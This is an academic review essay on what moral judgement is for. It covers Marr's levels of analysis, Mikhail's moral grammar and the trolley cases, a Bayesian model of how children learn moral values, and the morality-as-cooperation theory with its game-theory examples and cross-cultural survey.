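# What moral judgement is for: computational-level accounts of moral cognition

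## What it means to ask what moral judgement is for

Moral judgement is deciding whether an act is right or wrong, whether someone may do it, and how much blame they deserve if they do. Most psychological research on it concerns how people reach these verdicts. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, sorts existing models into those that identify the information that affects a verdict, such as whether a harm was intentional, and those that identify the mental process behind it, whether quick intuition or slower deliberation. A computational-level account instead describes the problem that moral judgement solves and explains why that is the right problem, but leaves open how the brain solves it.

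Researchers have made several proposals of this kind. Moral judgement might apply a grammar of rules, solve the recurring problems of cooperation, find the bargain that people would strike, let bystanders take the same side in a quarrel, or approximate what everyone affected would agree to without having to ask them. To choose between these proposals, researchers first need to know what a complete one would contain, and for that they have borrowed from the study of vision.

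### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that vision researchers knew a good deal about nerve cells and had programs that could handle particular scenes, but had not stated the task that both the cells and the programs were carrying out. In *Vision* (1982), he compared this to studying feathers to find out how birds fly, when the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who already knows some aerodynamics.

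Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level, now usually called the computational level, describes what the machine does and why. The register adds, so it takes 3 and 4 to 7 whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. The algorithmic level covers the notation and the steps. Most registers use decimal numerals, start from the rightmost digit and carry when a column goes over nine. The third level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register, but the register uses wires and transistors. Marr held that the three levels constrain each other only loosely, since many procedures can perform one task and many devices can run one procedure. This makes it possible to say something useful about a task before knowing much about the brain.

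Marr explains why a cash register adds rather than multiplies by starting from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, or on whether shoppers sort them into two piles and pay for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr wrote that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation for the register.

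That argument leaves out a premise. Taken as algebra, the conditions are the laws of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and addition is not the only operation that obeys them. A register that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four laws, but it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. The ordinary meaning of paying for two piles rules this register out, because a shopper who paid separately would hand over 7. So the argument works, but it relies on a fact about the world outside the machine, which is that separate payments add up in the shopper's purse.

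### The mapping and the reason

A computational-level account therefore needs both a mapping, which states exactly which outputs go with which inputs, and a reason why this mapping suits the task better than others would. Shagrir and Bechtel complain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that philosophers have rarely included both. Some take the computational level to be a loose statement of the task, such as "detect edges". The philosopher Frances Egan takes it to be only the mathematical function, which leaves out the reason.

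Their main illustration comes from depth perception. Each eye receives a slightly different image, and the visual system has to match each element in the left image with the element in the right image that comes from the same object. With four dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairings, and only 4 are correct. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system looks for a matching that meets two conditions: each dot has at most one partner, and the shift in position between partners changes smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions define the mapping, and they suit the physical world because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth. The same computation would not find the right partners in a world of spiky objects. Marr and Poggio later replaced their first algorithm because experiments on human vision gave evidence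 against it, but they kept the computational theory.

Accounts in moral psychology, too, can give a mapping without a reason for it, or a reason without a mapping. A list of rules that predicts people's verdicts is a mapping, but it may not explain why people have those rules and not different ones. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, reports a broad consensus across psychology, anthropology, economics and biology that morality helps people with differing interests make interdependent choices, meaning choices whose outcome for each person depends on what the others choose. This is a reason, or the beginning of one, but it is not a mapping because nobody could work out from it whether a particular act is wrong, which is probably also why the consensus is so broad.

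The reason does not have to show that the mapping is the best one. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that when a rule of thumb works, it also does so because it picks up some real relation in the environment. In another article, *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir say that a mechanism's environment determines which computations it needs to perform, and that it may fail to perform them. A computational-level account of morality can therefore treat some moral judgements as errors, which a summary of people's verdicts cannot do.

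### Where the fit comes from

Biologists have their own distinction, which overlaps with Marr's. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, separated four questions about any behaviour: how it develops over a lifetime, what mechanism produces it, how it evolved, and why it is adaptive. Bergman and Beehner stress in *Classic contributions* that the answers complement each other rather than compete. In *Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology*, Al-Shawaf proposes that Marr's computational theory roughly corresponds to Tinbergen's question about adaptive function, while algorithm and hardware are two sides of the question about mechanism.

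The computational level corresponds only roughly to evolutionary function. A cash register has a computational level but no evolutionary history, and a proof that some way of judging would solve a problem is not yet evidence that natural selection favoured it for solving that problem. In *The levels of analysis revisited*, MacDougall-Shackleton calls questions about ultimate function and questions about mechanism logically distinct, but allows that work on one can suggest hypotheses about the other.

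People's ability to reason adds a further complication for morality. Levine and colleagues contrast two ways an arrangement that suits everyone might arise. Biological or cultural evolution may produce it without anyone involved having reasoned about it, which is how Levine and colleagues suggest the felt duty to provide for one's children began. Or the people involved may work it out by reasoning. Evolution is slow and its results are rigid, whereas reasoning can deal with a situation nobody has met before. Two accounts that agree on the problem, and on its solution in all the familiar cases, could therefore still make different predictions about an unfamiliar one.

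Psychologists who would rather not assume a particular evolutionary history can use rational analysis, which John Anderson set out in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). The researcher states the goal of a cognitive system, describes its environment, assumes as little as possible about the system's limits, and derives the behaviour that would best serve the goal under those conditions. The researcher then compares this behaviour with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions about the goal, the environment or the limits and tries again.

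The limits can matter a great deal. Stenseke (2023) shows this with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Suppose a salad's taste depends on the combination of ingredients, so that pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes are each delicious but horrible together. The problem is easy to state. The input is a set of ingredients with a taste value for every possible combination, and the output is the combination with the highest value. But 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 different salads, and a customer who could imagine one per second would need about 34 years to consider them all. Taking every ingredient that tastes good by itself requires only 30 checks, but occasionally produces an unpleasant salad.

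Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time, information and computation, weighing accuracy against effort. By that standard, the quick method may well be the right one for somebody with a queue behind them. The idea makes rational analysis more realistic, but it also makes it easier to excuse any odd behaviour afterwards, since one can nearly always suppose that thinking harder would have taken too much time or effort.

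### Four meanings of "function"

The "function" of moral judgement can mean several things. The evolved function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and this effect need not be useful now. Al-Shawaf gives the example of birds that raise the chicks of brood parasites, species that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Loud begging and a brightly coloured gape trigger the mother's feeding response. The parasite chick provides both, so she feeds it, sometimes after it has killed her own young. The evolved function of her response is still to nourish her offspring, even though in this nest it feeds the parasite instead.

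An evolved function is also distinct from a person's aims. Someone who returns a lost wallet may want only to do the right thing, even if honesty spread among our ancestors because honest people found more partners. Finding out what that person wants takes different evidence, such as whether they still return the wallet when nobody could ever know. A self-serving evolved function therefore does not show that people are secretly self-serving.

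Moral justification is also a separate matter. Levine and colleagues discuss a worker who accepts a very low wage and very poor conditions because there is truly no better option. The deal leaves both sides better off than no deal would, and bargaining theory predicts that it will favour the stronger side. Many people still think something is wrong with it, although Levine and colleagues add that many also feel drawn to the view that whatever both sides accept is permissible. If moral judgement turned out to have evolved to find deals of just this kind, that discovery about human history would not settle whether the employer treats the worker justly.

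### The granola bar

Levine and colleagues mention a case simple enough to use in comparing theories. A worker is hungry and knows that a colleague, who is not there to ask, keeps granola bars in her desk. May he take one? Imagining what she would say is a natural way to answer, but it already assumes a hypothesis about how moral judgement works. Before adopting any hypothesis, it helps to go through the four matters that a full specification of the problem has to settle.

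A computational-level account has to state its inputs, meaning the facts that can change the verdict. Candidates include how hungry the worker is, how many bars there are, whether he means to replace the one he takes, what the colleague has let people take in the past, and what would happen to her supply if the whole office did the same. Guglielmo's review adds the inputs that recur in models of blame, namely whether the person caused the harm, whether he did so intentionally, and what he believed and wanted. Leaving a fact out amounts to predicting that changing it alone won't change the verdict. For example, if the account omits what the colleague would have said, changing only her likely answer should make no difference.

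An account also needs to specify the output, because "moral judgement" covers several kinds of verdict, which can differ for the same act. Guglielmo describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman about Jenny, who is welding metal in a sculpture class. The story varied in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed that she would, and whether the partner got burnt. Judgements of how wrongly she had acted depended on her beliefs and desires and hardly at all on the outcome. Judgements of blame depended on the outcome as well. If the same pattern holds in the office, and the bar turns out to have been the only food the colleague had for a long shift, people will blame the worker more for taking it without judging his act much more wrong. It also matters who is judging, because an account that fits the worker's conscience, which governs what he himself does, may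 not fit condemnation, which is a third party's judgement that he has done wrong.

Next, a computational-level account needs a standard of success that determines whether "yes, take it" is a correct answer. This standard has to be more definite than "it promotes cooperation". For example, the answer might be correct if it matches what the colleague would have accepted, or if it produces the greatest total benefit for the two of them.

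When people say what moral judgement is for, they most often leave out whose success counts. A co-worker who loudly condemns a theft may gain a reputation for honesty but cause a week of bad feeling in the office. The condemnation has then served the co-worker's own interest but failed to keep the peace. Evolutionary accounts normally count effects on the descendants of the person who has the trait, while accounts based on agreement count what each affected party stands to gain. Two theorists who both say that moral judgement "works" may therefore mean that it benefits different people.

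### How to test a claim about function

Claims about a trait's function are easy to invent, but Al-Shawaf argues that researchers can test them through what they imply about how the trait works today. He is replying to the common complaint that nobody can go back and watch a trait evolve. If disgust evolved to reduce infection, then what disgusts people everywhere should be what carries disease, and people should be more easily disgusted when their immune defences are low and less disgusted by their own kin. He cites evidence for each prediction. The hypothesis that humans have a system for avoiding incest makes even more specific predictions about inputs. The system should respond to having grown up in the same home as someone, and to having seen one's own mother breastfeed them, because both were signs of a sibling for our ancestors. A claim about the function of moral judgement should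 make predictions this specific.

However, a successful prediction supports one function to the extent that rival functions would have led us to expect something else. Al-Shawaf also lists the universality of disgust among the successes of the infection hypothesis, but an emotion that evolved for a different purpose could be just as universal. Suppose the colleague has forty granola bars and would never miss one, but has told everybody to keep out of her desk. The worker gains more than she loses, so if moral judgement serves to raise the total benefit, we would expect people to let him take the bar, whereas if it serves to find what both parties would accept, we would expect them not to.

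A defender of total benefit can reply that the colleague's annoyance at finding someone in her desk is also a loss. That may be true, but somebody has to settle how large the annoyance is before collecting the verdicts, for example by asking a separate group of people how much they would mind. Almost any pattern of judgement is the best possible one under some set of assumptions about the goal, the environment and how much effort thinking takes. A researcher who first learns that people forbid taking the bar, and then sets the annoyance just high enough to produce that verdict, has only restated it.

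## Moral grammar, or the rules of judgement without their purpose

English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that moral judgement might work similarly, and the legal scholar John Mikhail has since built a theory on the comparison. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) takes five questions from Noam Chomsky's linguistics: what people with moral knowledge know, how they acquired it, how they use it, how the brain implements it, and how it evolved. He also appeals directly to Marr and concentrates on the computational level.

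Mikhail gives two arguments for the theory. The first is that people can judge an apparently unlimited number of acts they have never come across before, so they cannot be looking up verdicts in a memorised list. They must generate them from rules, which he calls a moral grammar. The second is that children draw moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. Three- and four-year-olds, for example, use a person's intention to tell apart two acts with the same result. Mikhail infers that part of the grammar is innate, which is a much more contentious claim than that people have rules.

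### From a story to a verdict

Researchers have tested the theory mainly with two stories. In both, a runaway train is about to kill five men. In Bystander, someone can throw a switch and turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the train is to throw a man off a bridge into its path.

Mikhail and two colleagues put these cases to 40 people in the late 1990s. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, reports a chi-square statistic of 29.0 for the difference between the cases. If twenty people judged each case, only three of the forty went against the majority, so at least 90% said that throwing the switch was permissible and at most 10% said the same of throwing the man. The sample was small, but Cushman (2013) cites several later studies in which a great majority accepted the sacrifice in the first case and only a small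 minority did in the second.

The participants had trouble explaining their judgements. One said, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." For Mikhail, this is what we should expect if moral judgement follows a grammar, since speakers usually can't state the rules of their language either.

He thinks that people turn each story into a structured description of the act before they judge it. They pick out the events and put them in chronological order. They work out which events cause which, and which effects are good or bad for someone. Then they infer what the agent intends. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, they assume the agent is aiming at the good effects and not the bad ones. The result is an act tree, a diagram with the agent's end at the top, the means leading up to it, and the side effects branching off. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The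 Mental Representation of Human Action*, recommend that theorists use such trees to set out exactly what they think people represent.

Timing distinguishes the two cases. In Bystander, the five men are safe as soon as the train turns, and it hits the other man only afterwards. An event that follows the end cannot be a means to it, so hitting the man goes on the side-effect branch. In Footbridge, the five are not safe until the train has hit the man, so hitting him is part of the means, along with grabbing and throwing him.

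Mikhail's trees show the man's death as a side effect in both cases, although people often summarise the contrast less precisely by calling it a means in one and a side effect in the other. In Footbridge, the plan works only if the train hits the man, but the five would be just as safe if he survived. The cases differ in the position of the battery in the tree. Battery is the legal term for harmful or offensive contact with someone who has not consented to it.

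Two rules then produce the verdicts. One prohibits intentional battery. The other, the principle of double effect, can permit an act with a bad effect if the agent does not intend that effect as an end or a means, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option is available. Throwing the switch meets these conditions, but throwing the man does not, because the agent commits battery as a means of saving the five.

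Bystander and Footbridge also differ in other ways, most obviously that only Footbridge involves laying hands on somebody. A cleaner comparison uses a variant of Bystander in which the side track loops back to the five. The agent still throws a switch, but the train would return and kill the five if the man were not there to stop it. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2015) include this loop among their cases and compute intention by counterfactual contrasts. If the man were absent, throwing the switch would still save the five in Bystander but not in the loop case. If double effect alone determines people's verdicts, they should judge the loop case as they judge Footbridge, even though it looks much more like Bystander.

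### Emotion and what comes before it

The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the same pair of cases in terms of emotion. He proposed that people react with alarm to an act that is likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person, unless the harm comes from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing a man off a bridge fits this description, and the alarm usually overrides any calculation weighing five lives against one. Diverting a train only deflects an existing threat, so the calculation prevails.

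Mikhail objects that this leaves out the first step. Readers must work out who is doing what to whom before a story can alarm them, and Greene did not say how they do so. Mikhail also argues that the three features give wrong answers in simple cases. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg causes serious bodily harm to a particular person without deflecting a threat onto anyone, yet few people would forbid it. The prohibition of battery gives the right answer here because the patient has consented. Mikhail adds in *Any Animal Whatever* that 22 of the 25 stories Greene used to elicit emotion describe what a lawyer would at first sight class as battery or homicide. The emotion may therefore accompany a judgement that an unconscious computation has already produced.

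Greene and his colleagues have largely accepted that some computation has to precede the emotion. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, set out this objection and look for a way to reconcile the two views. The objection shows that people interpret a story before they react to it, but Mikhail also needs to show that they interpret it in legal categories. An interpretation as crude as "he is shoving somebody" might be enough to trigger the emotion, which might then produce the judgement.

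### Is the grammar innate?

Mikhail's claim that the grammar is innate has drawn more criticism than his analysis of the trolley cases. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Jesse Prinz (2007) accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but is not persuaded by the evidence for an innate faculty. A trait can be universal because people everywhere face similar problems and learn similar lessons from them.

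Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) used a large web survey and data from patients with brain damage to argue that some moral judgements are universal and rest on principles people have no conscious access to. They conclude that people could not have learned these principles from explicit teaching. That seems fair, but children also learn a great deal by watching. Researchers also dispute whether the judgements are universal. In a doctoral thesis on the evidence for innateness, Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili points out that some cultures show more internal agreement than others, and questions whether double effect is a universal principle.

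Mikhail says in *Universal moral grammar* that none of the evidence for an innate moral faculty is conclusive, but that together it gives "at least modest support". Variation among moral systems does not refute him, because they could share a universal grammar despite their differences, just as Chomsky holds that Japanese and Arabic do. In his diagram of the analogy, Mikhail leaves open how much moral grammars differ. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has said how different two moral systems would have to be to count against it.

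Greene and Young (2020) recall the hope of finding a dedicated "moral organ" in the brain. They compare morality to vehicles, which can have pedals, sails or nuclear reactors and share only a purpose. Miklós Kürthy's *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (2019) defends a specialised faculty against this and other objections, including the suggestion that moral judgement needs no principles. Kürthy amends Mikhail's argument about unlimited new cases but keeps its conclusion that a theory has to appeal to principles of some kind. If neuroscientists never find a moral organ, that will count against a specialised faculty, but it won't show that Mikhail has the rules wrong, because general-purpose machinery can run a very specific set of rules.

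### A learner who works out what others value

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) agree with Mikhail that children learn a lot from little evidence, but they rely less on innate content. In their account, children are born disposed to give some weight to other people's welfare and must learn how much weight to give to whom. Societies differ on this, for example on whether hiring one's brother is corruption or a duty.

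The model starts with a formula for how much person *i* values an outcome:

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × Σ α(i, j) × R(j)

R(i) is *i*'s own welfare, and the sum runs over everybody else. The number γ is the weight on other people in general, and α(i, j) is how much *i* cares about person *j* in particular. Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone they might meet, so the model computes each one from *i*'s relationships with *j*, who may be kin, a member of *i*'s group, someone with whom *i* exchanges favours, a fellow member of a wider cooperative community, or simply a person. These five relationships and the weight on oneself, which fixes γ, make six principles. A person's weights on the six add up to one, and α(i, j) is the sum of the weights for the relationships *i* has with *j*, plus any personal attachment.

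Suppose the hungry worker puts 0.5 of his weight on himself, 0.3 on his group and 0.2 on all people. The group weight and the all-people weight both apply to his colleague, so her α is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. A loss to her counts for 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while a gain to him counts for 0.5. He will tend to leave the granola bar alone only if she would lose more than twice what he would gain. If the desk belonged to a stranger outside his group, the loss would have to be more than five times his gain.

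A child can see people's choices but not their weights. Someone who gives up a lot to help a cousin probably puts a heavy weight on kin, and will probably value a newly discovered cousin too. The learner in the model uses Bayes' rule to infer weights from choices. It also assumes that the weights of a group's members are scattered around a group average, so it can learn something about the rest by watching one member. Statisticians call this hierarchical inference because it estimates the individual and the group together.

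The learner must then settle on weights of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that two pressures shape them. External alignment moves the learner's weights towards those of the people it values, starting with a caregiver. Internal alignment removes conflicts between the learner's principles and its feelings. For example, a father who looks down on gay people and then discovers that his own child is gay loves someone whom, by his principles, he should value less. He can resolve the conflict by putting more weight on people in general.

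### Twenty simulated people

The evidence for the model comes from simulations of a society of 20 agents in two groups. Learners watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions in which an agent either gave up something of its own to help someone or chose which of two others to help. Most of the decisions came from the learner's own kin and group. Learners quickly recovered the weights of those agents but remained quite unsure about the other group. The data are "sparse" only in a relative sense, since 500 decisions is an average of 25 per agent.

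The researchers also ran the society over many generations, beginning with agents who cared mainly about kin and their own group. In each generation, some agents formed an attachment to another agent picked at random. When 5% did so, very little changed. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial values were dominant after three generations. When agents instead formed attachments to those they interacted with most, who were usually from their own group, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake parochial ones even at 25%. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, values changed little or not at all, whatever percentage of agents formed attachments.

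Impartial societies stayed impartial when their members formed attachments within their own group, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a possible "moral ratchet". Those simulations included no hatred, but in a separate simulation of a single learner, hatred of one individual was enough to narrow impartial values. The ratchet therefore depends on which feelings the researchers included, all of which they specified by hand. No human participants took part, so the results show what such a mechanism could do but are not yet evidence that children have it.

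The two theories compete less directly than they seem to. The formula above depends only on how everyone's welfare turns out, so it cannot distinguish Bystander from Footbridge, which both end with one stranger dead and five alive. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the utility of any act that violates a rule such as double effect. Mikhail's grammar is designed to determine whether an act violates that rule. Conversely, the learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model needs some principles to put weights on, and they leave open whether those are innate. The two sides still differ over how much a child has to start with, and the simulations cannot settle this because the learner had the six principles from the beginning.

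### Why these rules?

Mikhail's grammar is about as precise a mapping as moral psychology has produced. It takes a described event and returns a verdict, by steps that a critic can check one at a time. But it does not explain why a mind should treat harm as a means so differently from harm as a side effect. Mikhail calls Greene's evolutionary rationale "compelling" and lists evolution among his five questions, but he does not derive double effect from any problem that our ancestors had to solve. He also points out that lawyers use the same scheme of ends, means and side effects in fields as different as the laws of war and charitable tax deductions. This suggests that the distinction serves some purpose, though it does not show which one.

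Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain what moral learning is for but say little about the purpose of what the child learns. External alignment succeeds when the learner's weights match those of the people the learner values, so a follower who perfectly absorbs a demagogue's contempt for outsiders has learned well by this measure. The researchers mention bargaining and the evolution of cooperation as possible sources of the six principles, to be explored in later work.

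If we don't know what moral rules are for, it is hard to tell when the rules themselves are mistaken. A moral grammarian can attribute a judgement to tiredness or distraction, as a linguist does with a slip of the tongue. But if rested and attentive people judge that throwing the man off the bridge is forbidden, that judgement is correct by definition, and we cannot ask whether they are all making the same error.

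Leaving out purpose may also make the mapping itself less accurate. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 participants in total, in which people's opinion of a rule's value affected how they applied it, sometimes against its literal wording. To take a hypothetical case, someone might judge that an office rule against opening other people's desks does not forbid opening a drawer with smoke coming out of it. The studies concerned explicit rules, and tacit rules may work differently. Still, if people consult a rule's purpose when they apply it, a theory that leaves purposes out will predict some verdicts wrongly.

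This matters in the case of the granola bar. Taking it is not battery, so the grammar needs a further rule, perhaps one against taking people's property without their consent. Double effect can't excuse the worker, because taking the bar is his means of getting fed. Now suppose that his colleague has always told people to help themselves while she was sitting there. A grammarian who already knows people's verdicts can write the rule so that this counts as consent when she is away, or so that it doesn't. To predict the verdicts, the grammarian would have to know what the rule is for.

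## Morality as a set of solutions to cooperation problems

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) proposes that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. This theory, called morality-as-cooperation, explains seven kinds of moral rule. For example, a rule against taking what somebody else already has may exist to prevent fights.

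The theory relies on game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices. In a zero-sum game, such as a bet between two people, one player wins exactly what the other loses. In a non-zero-sum game, some outcomes are better for both players than others, so they can gain by cooperating. Our ancestors repeatedly faced several such games. Each was an adaptive problem, meaning that people who behaved in some ways left more descendants than people who behaved in others. People have also invented solutions and passed them on. Since the games have different solutions, Curry and colleagues expect several kinds of moral rule.

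| Problem | Strategy that solves it | Rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to help, when relatives carry copies of one's own genes | Recognise kin, and help them when the benefit to shared genes outweighs the cost | Care for your children, help your family, avoid incest |
| How to act together without knowing what others will do | Follow traditions, leaders, signals or badges of membership | Be loyal to your group and adopt its customs |
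| How to exchange favours when some people take and never give | Cooperate only with those who cooperate | Return favours, pay debts, avenge injuries, make amends |
| How to win a disputed resource without a fight | Display reliable signs of strength | Be brave |
| How to lose a disputed resource without a fight | Defer to the stronger side | Respect your superiors |
| How to settle a dispute over something divisible | Divide it by bargaining power, so equally between equals | Be fair and willing to compromise |
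| How to settle a dispute when one side already has the thing | Leave it with whoever had it first | Do not steal |

Curry and colleagues count displays of strength as cooperation because both rivals gain if the weaker one can see that he would lose and backs off before anyone gets hurt.

### Two of the games in numbers

Suppose two foragers plan to hunt together but have not agreed where to meet. Each can go to the river or the hill, and a joint hunt is worth 2 to each of them. In each cell, the left number is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows.

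| | Other goes to river | Other goes to hill |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to river** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Go to hill** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

People who want to meet have no conflict of interest, but they may still miss each other. Any shared custom solves the problem, and meeting at the river works as well as meeting at the hill. The resulting rule is to do whatever one's own group does, so the theory predicts different customs in different places.

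A contest over a possession is harder. Suppose two people fight over a fruit worth 4, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury worth −10. Each then gets −3 on average, the mean of 4 and −10. If both hold back, they share the fruit.

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

A population of yielders would not last, because a fighter among them gets 4 while they get 2 from each other. A population of fighters would not last either, because someone who yields to them gets 0 instead of −3. But suppose that people fight for what they already hold and yield when the other person got there first. If each is the holder half the time, they average 2 and never fight. Nobody gains by abandoning this rule, because someone who always fights gets 4 as the holder and −3 as the latecomer, an average of 0.5, and someone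 who always yields averages 1.

The opposite rule, under which the holder always gives way to the latecomer, produces the same average payoffs. The payoffs therefore explain why people need some rule about who yields, but not why the rule favours possession. Something else has to explain that, such as the effort the holder has already put in, or the nuisance of goods changing hands at every meeting. Curry and colleagues point out that many other species respect prior possession, which suggests that the reason is general.

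### Sixty societies

If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven kinds of behaviour. Curry and colleagues looked for exceptions in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how particular peoples live). They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, and at least one professional ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

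The researchers collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and searched the rest by topic and keyword. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad, and judged 1,426 relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those. Agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fair division it was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted all sharing, not just sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

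"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 observations of how people in 60 societies judged seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and in 961 of them the behaviour was judged morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid of anyone. Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, help for family in 47, help for the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, respect for superiors in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9. Societies with more paragraphs in the ethnographic archive tended to show more of the seven behaviours, so some of the gaps probably reflect thin records.

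The coding instructions make the score of 961 to 1 less impressive. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and words like "loyalty", "bravery" and "theft" already express approval or disapproval. An ethnographer who saw people freely using each other's tools would report that they shared their tools, not that they approved of theft. The instructions also defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so praise for robbing outsiders need not have counted against the theory.

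The coders also looked only for the seven behaviours, so the study cannot show that morality consists of nothing else. They could not measure how strongly people held each value, or which value took priority when two conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others the reverse. They predict that each society will give most weight to the kinds of cooperation that bring the most benefit there, but they could not test this. The results are evidence against the more extreme forms of moral relativism, but they are much weaker evidence that cooperation explains the agreement, because almost any theory of morality would predict that people everywhere praise those who look after their families.

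Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer search the ethnographies for words associated with each of the seven values. They checked the results against the earlier hand coding. Most of the values again appeared in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The larger sample makes it less likely that whole societies lack these values, but searching for words chosen to fit the theory will not reveal an eighth value. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead from traditional societies' lists of acts that bring divine punishment. This approach has a better chance of finding moral concerns that the theory leaves out.

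### Separate problems, separate systems

In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that their theory is not psychological, since it leaves out reason, emotion and development. Curry and colleagues reply that it is a higher-level theory about function that researchers can use to derive predictions about psychology. In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019) make a more definite claim about the mind. They argue that natural selection would have produced a separate system for each kind of social problem, and that a single moral faculty is unlikely to exist.

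They argue that behaviour suited to one kind of relationship would have failed in another. Friends have to return favours to stay friends, but close relatives keep helping each other without any return. Cooperation in a group breaks down unless somebody punishes free riders, whereas two people can sustain it without punishment if each is free to find another partner. Each kind of situation therefore needs a separate system, with its own concepts and feelings and a way to detect from cues when that situation has come up.

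The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, follow different rules for different foods. They share meat and honey widely in the band but share most gathered plants only within the family or with particular partners. All of these foods take effort to get, but hunting also depends heavily on luck, and hunters in tribal societies come home with nothing on more than half their trips. If two hunters each succeed half the time, independently, each family eating alone goes without meat on half the days. If the families share, they go without only when both hunters fail, on a quarter of the days. The amount gathered varies much less, and mostly with effort, so sharing plants would offer little insurance.

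Cosmides and colleagues propose that people have at least two sharing programs, and that signs of bad luck activate one of them. They also raise the alternative that foragers inherited these customs from earlier generations who found that they worked. The Ache pattern fits both explanations. A better test would be to check whether people whose traditions do not cover the case still change their views on sharing when a failure looks like bad luck instead of laziness.

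If the mind does contain several such systems, they will sometimes conflict, and the mind will need a way to resolve the conflict. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose a further system that does this. It gives each conflicting value a weight, works out which options are available, and selects the one it ranks as most right. On this account, we are aware of the resulting feeling but not of the calculation.

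### Weighing civilians against soldiers

Trolley cases cannot show whether people strike a balance between values, because they offer only all-or-nothing choices. Guzmán and colleagues therefore wrote a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it against the wishes of their civilians. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose an intermediate level of bombing, which saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

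The 1,745 American participants judged 21 versions of this dilemma, with different numbers of people at risk, and then judged all 21 again after one change to the story. For about half of them, the civilians now supported the war, and for the others, the soldiers were volunteers. Seventy-one percent of participants chose some of the compromises in at least one round. They also favoured saving more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

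The average answers fit a formula that, in slightly simplified form, is:

rightness = √(α × c) + √((1 − α) × s)

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, and α is the weight on civilians. In the original story, α was 0.61. With that weight, sparing every civilian in the example above scores 1.56 and saving every soldier scores 1.53, but sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers scores 2.19. Compromises score well because the square roots make each further life on one side add less than the one before. α rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers and fell to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war.

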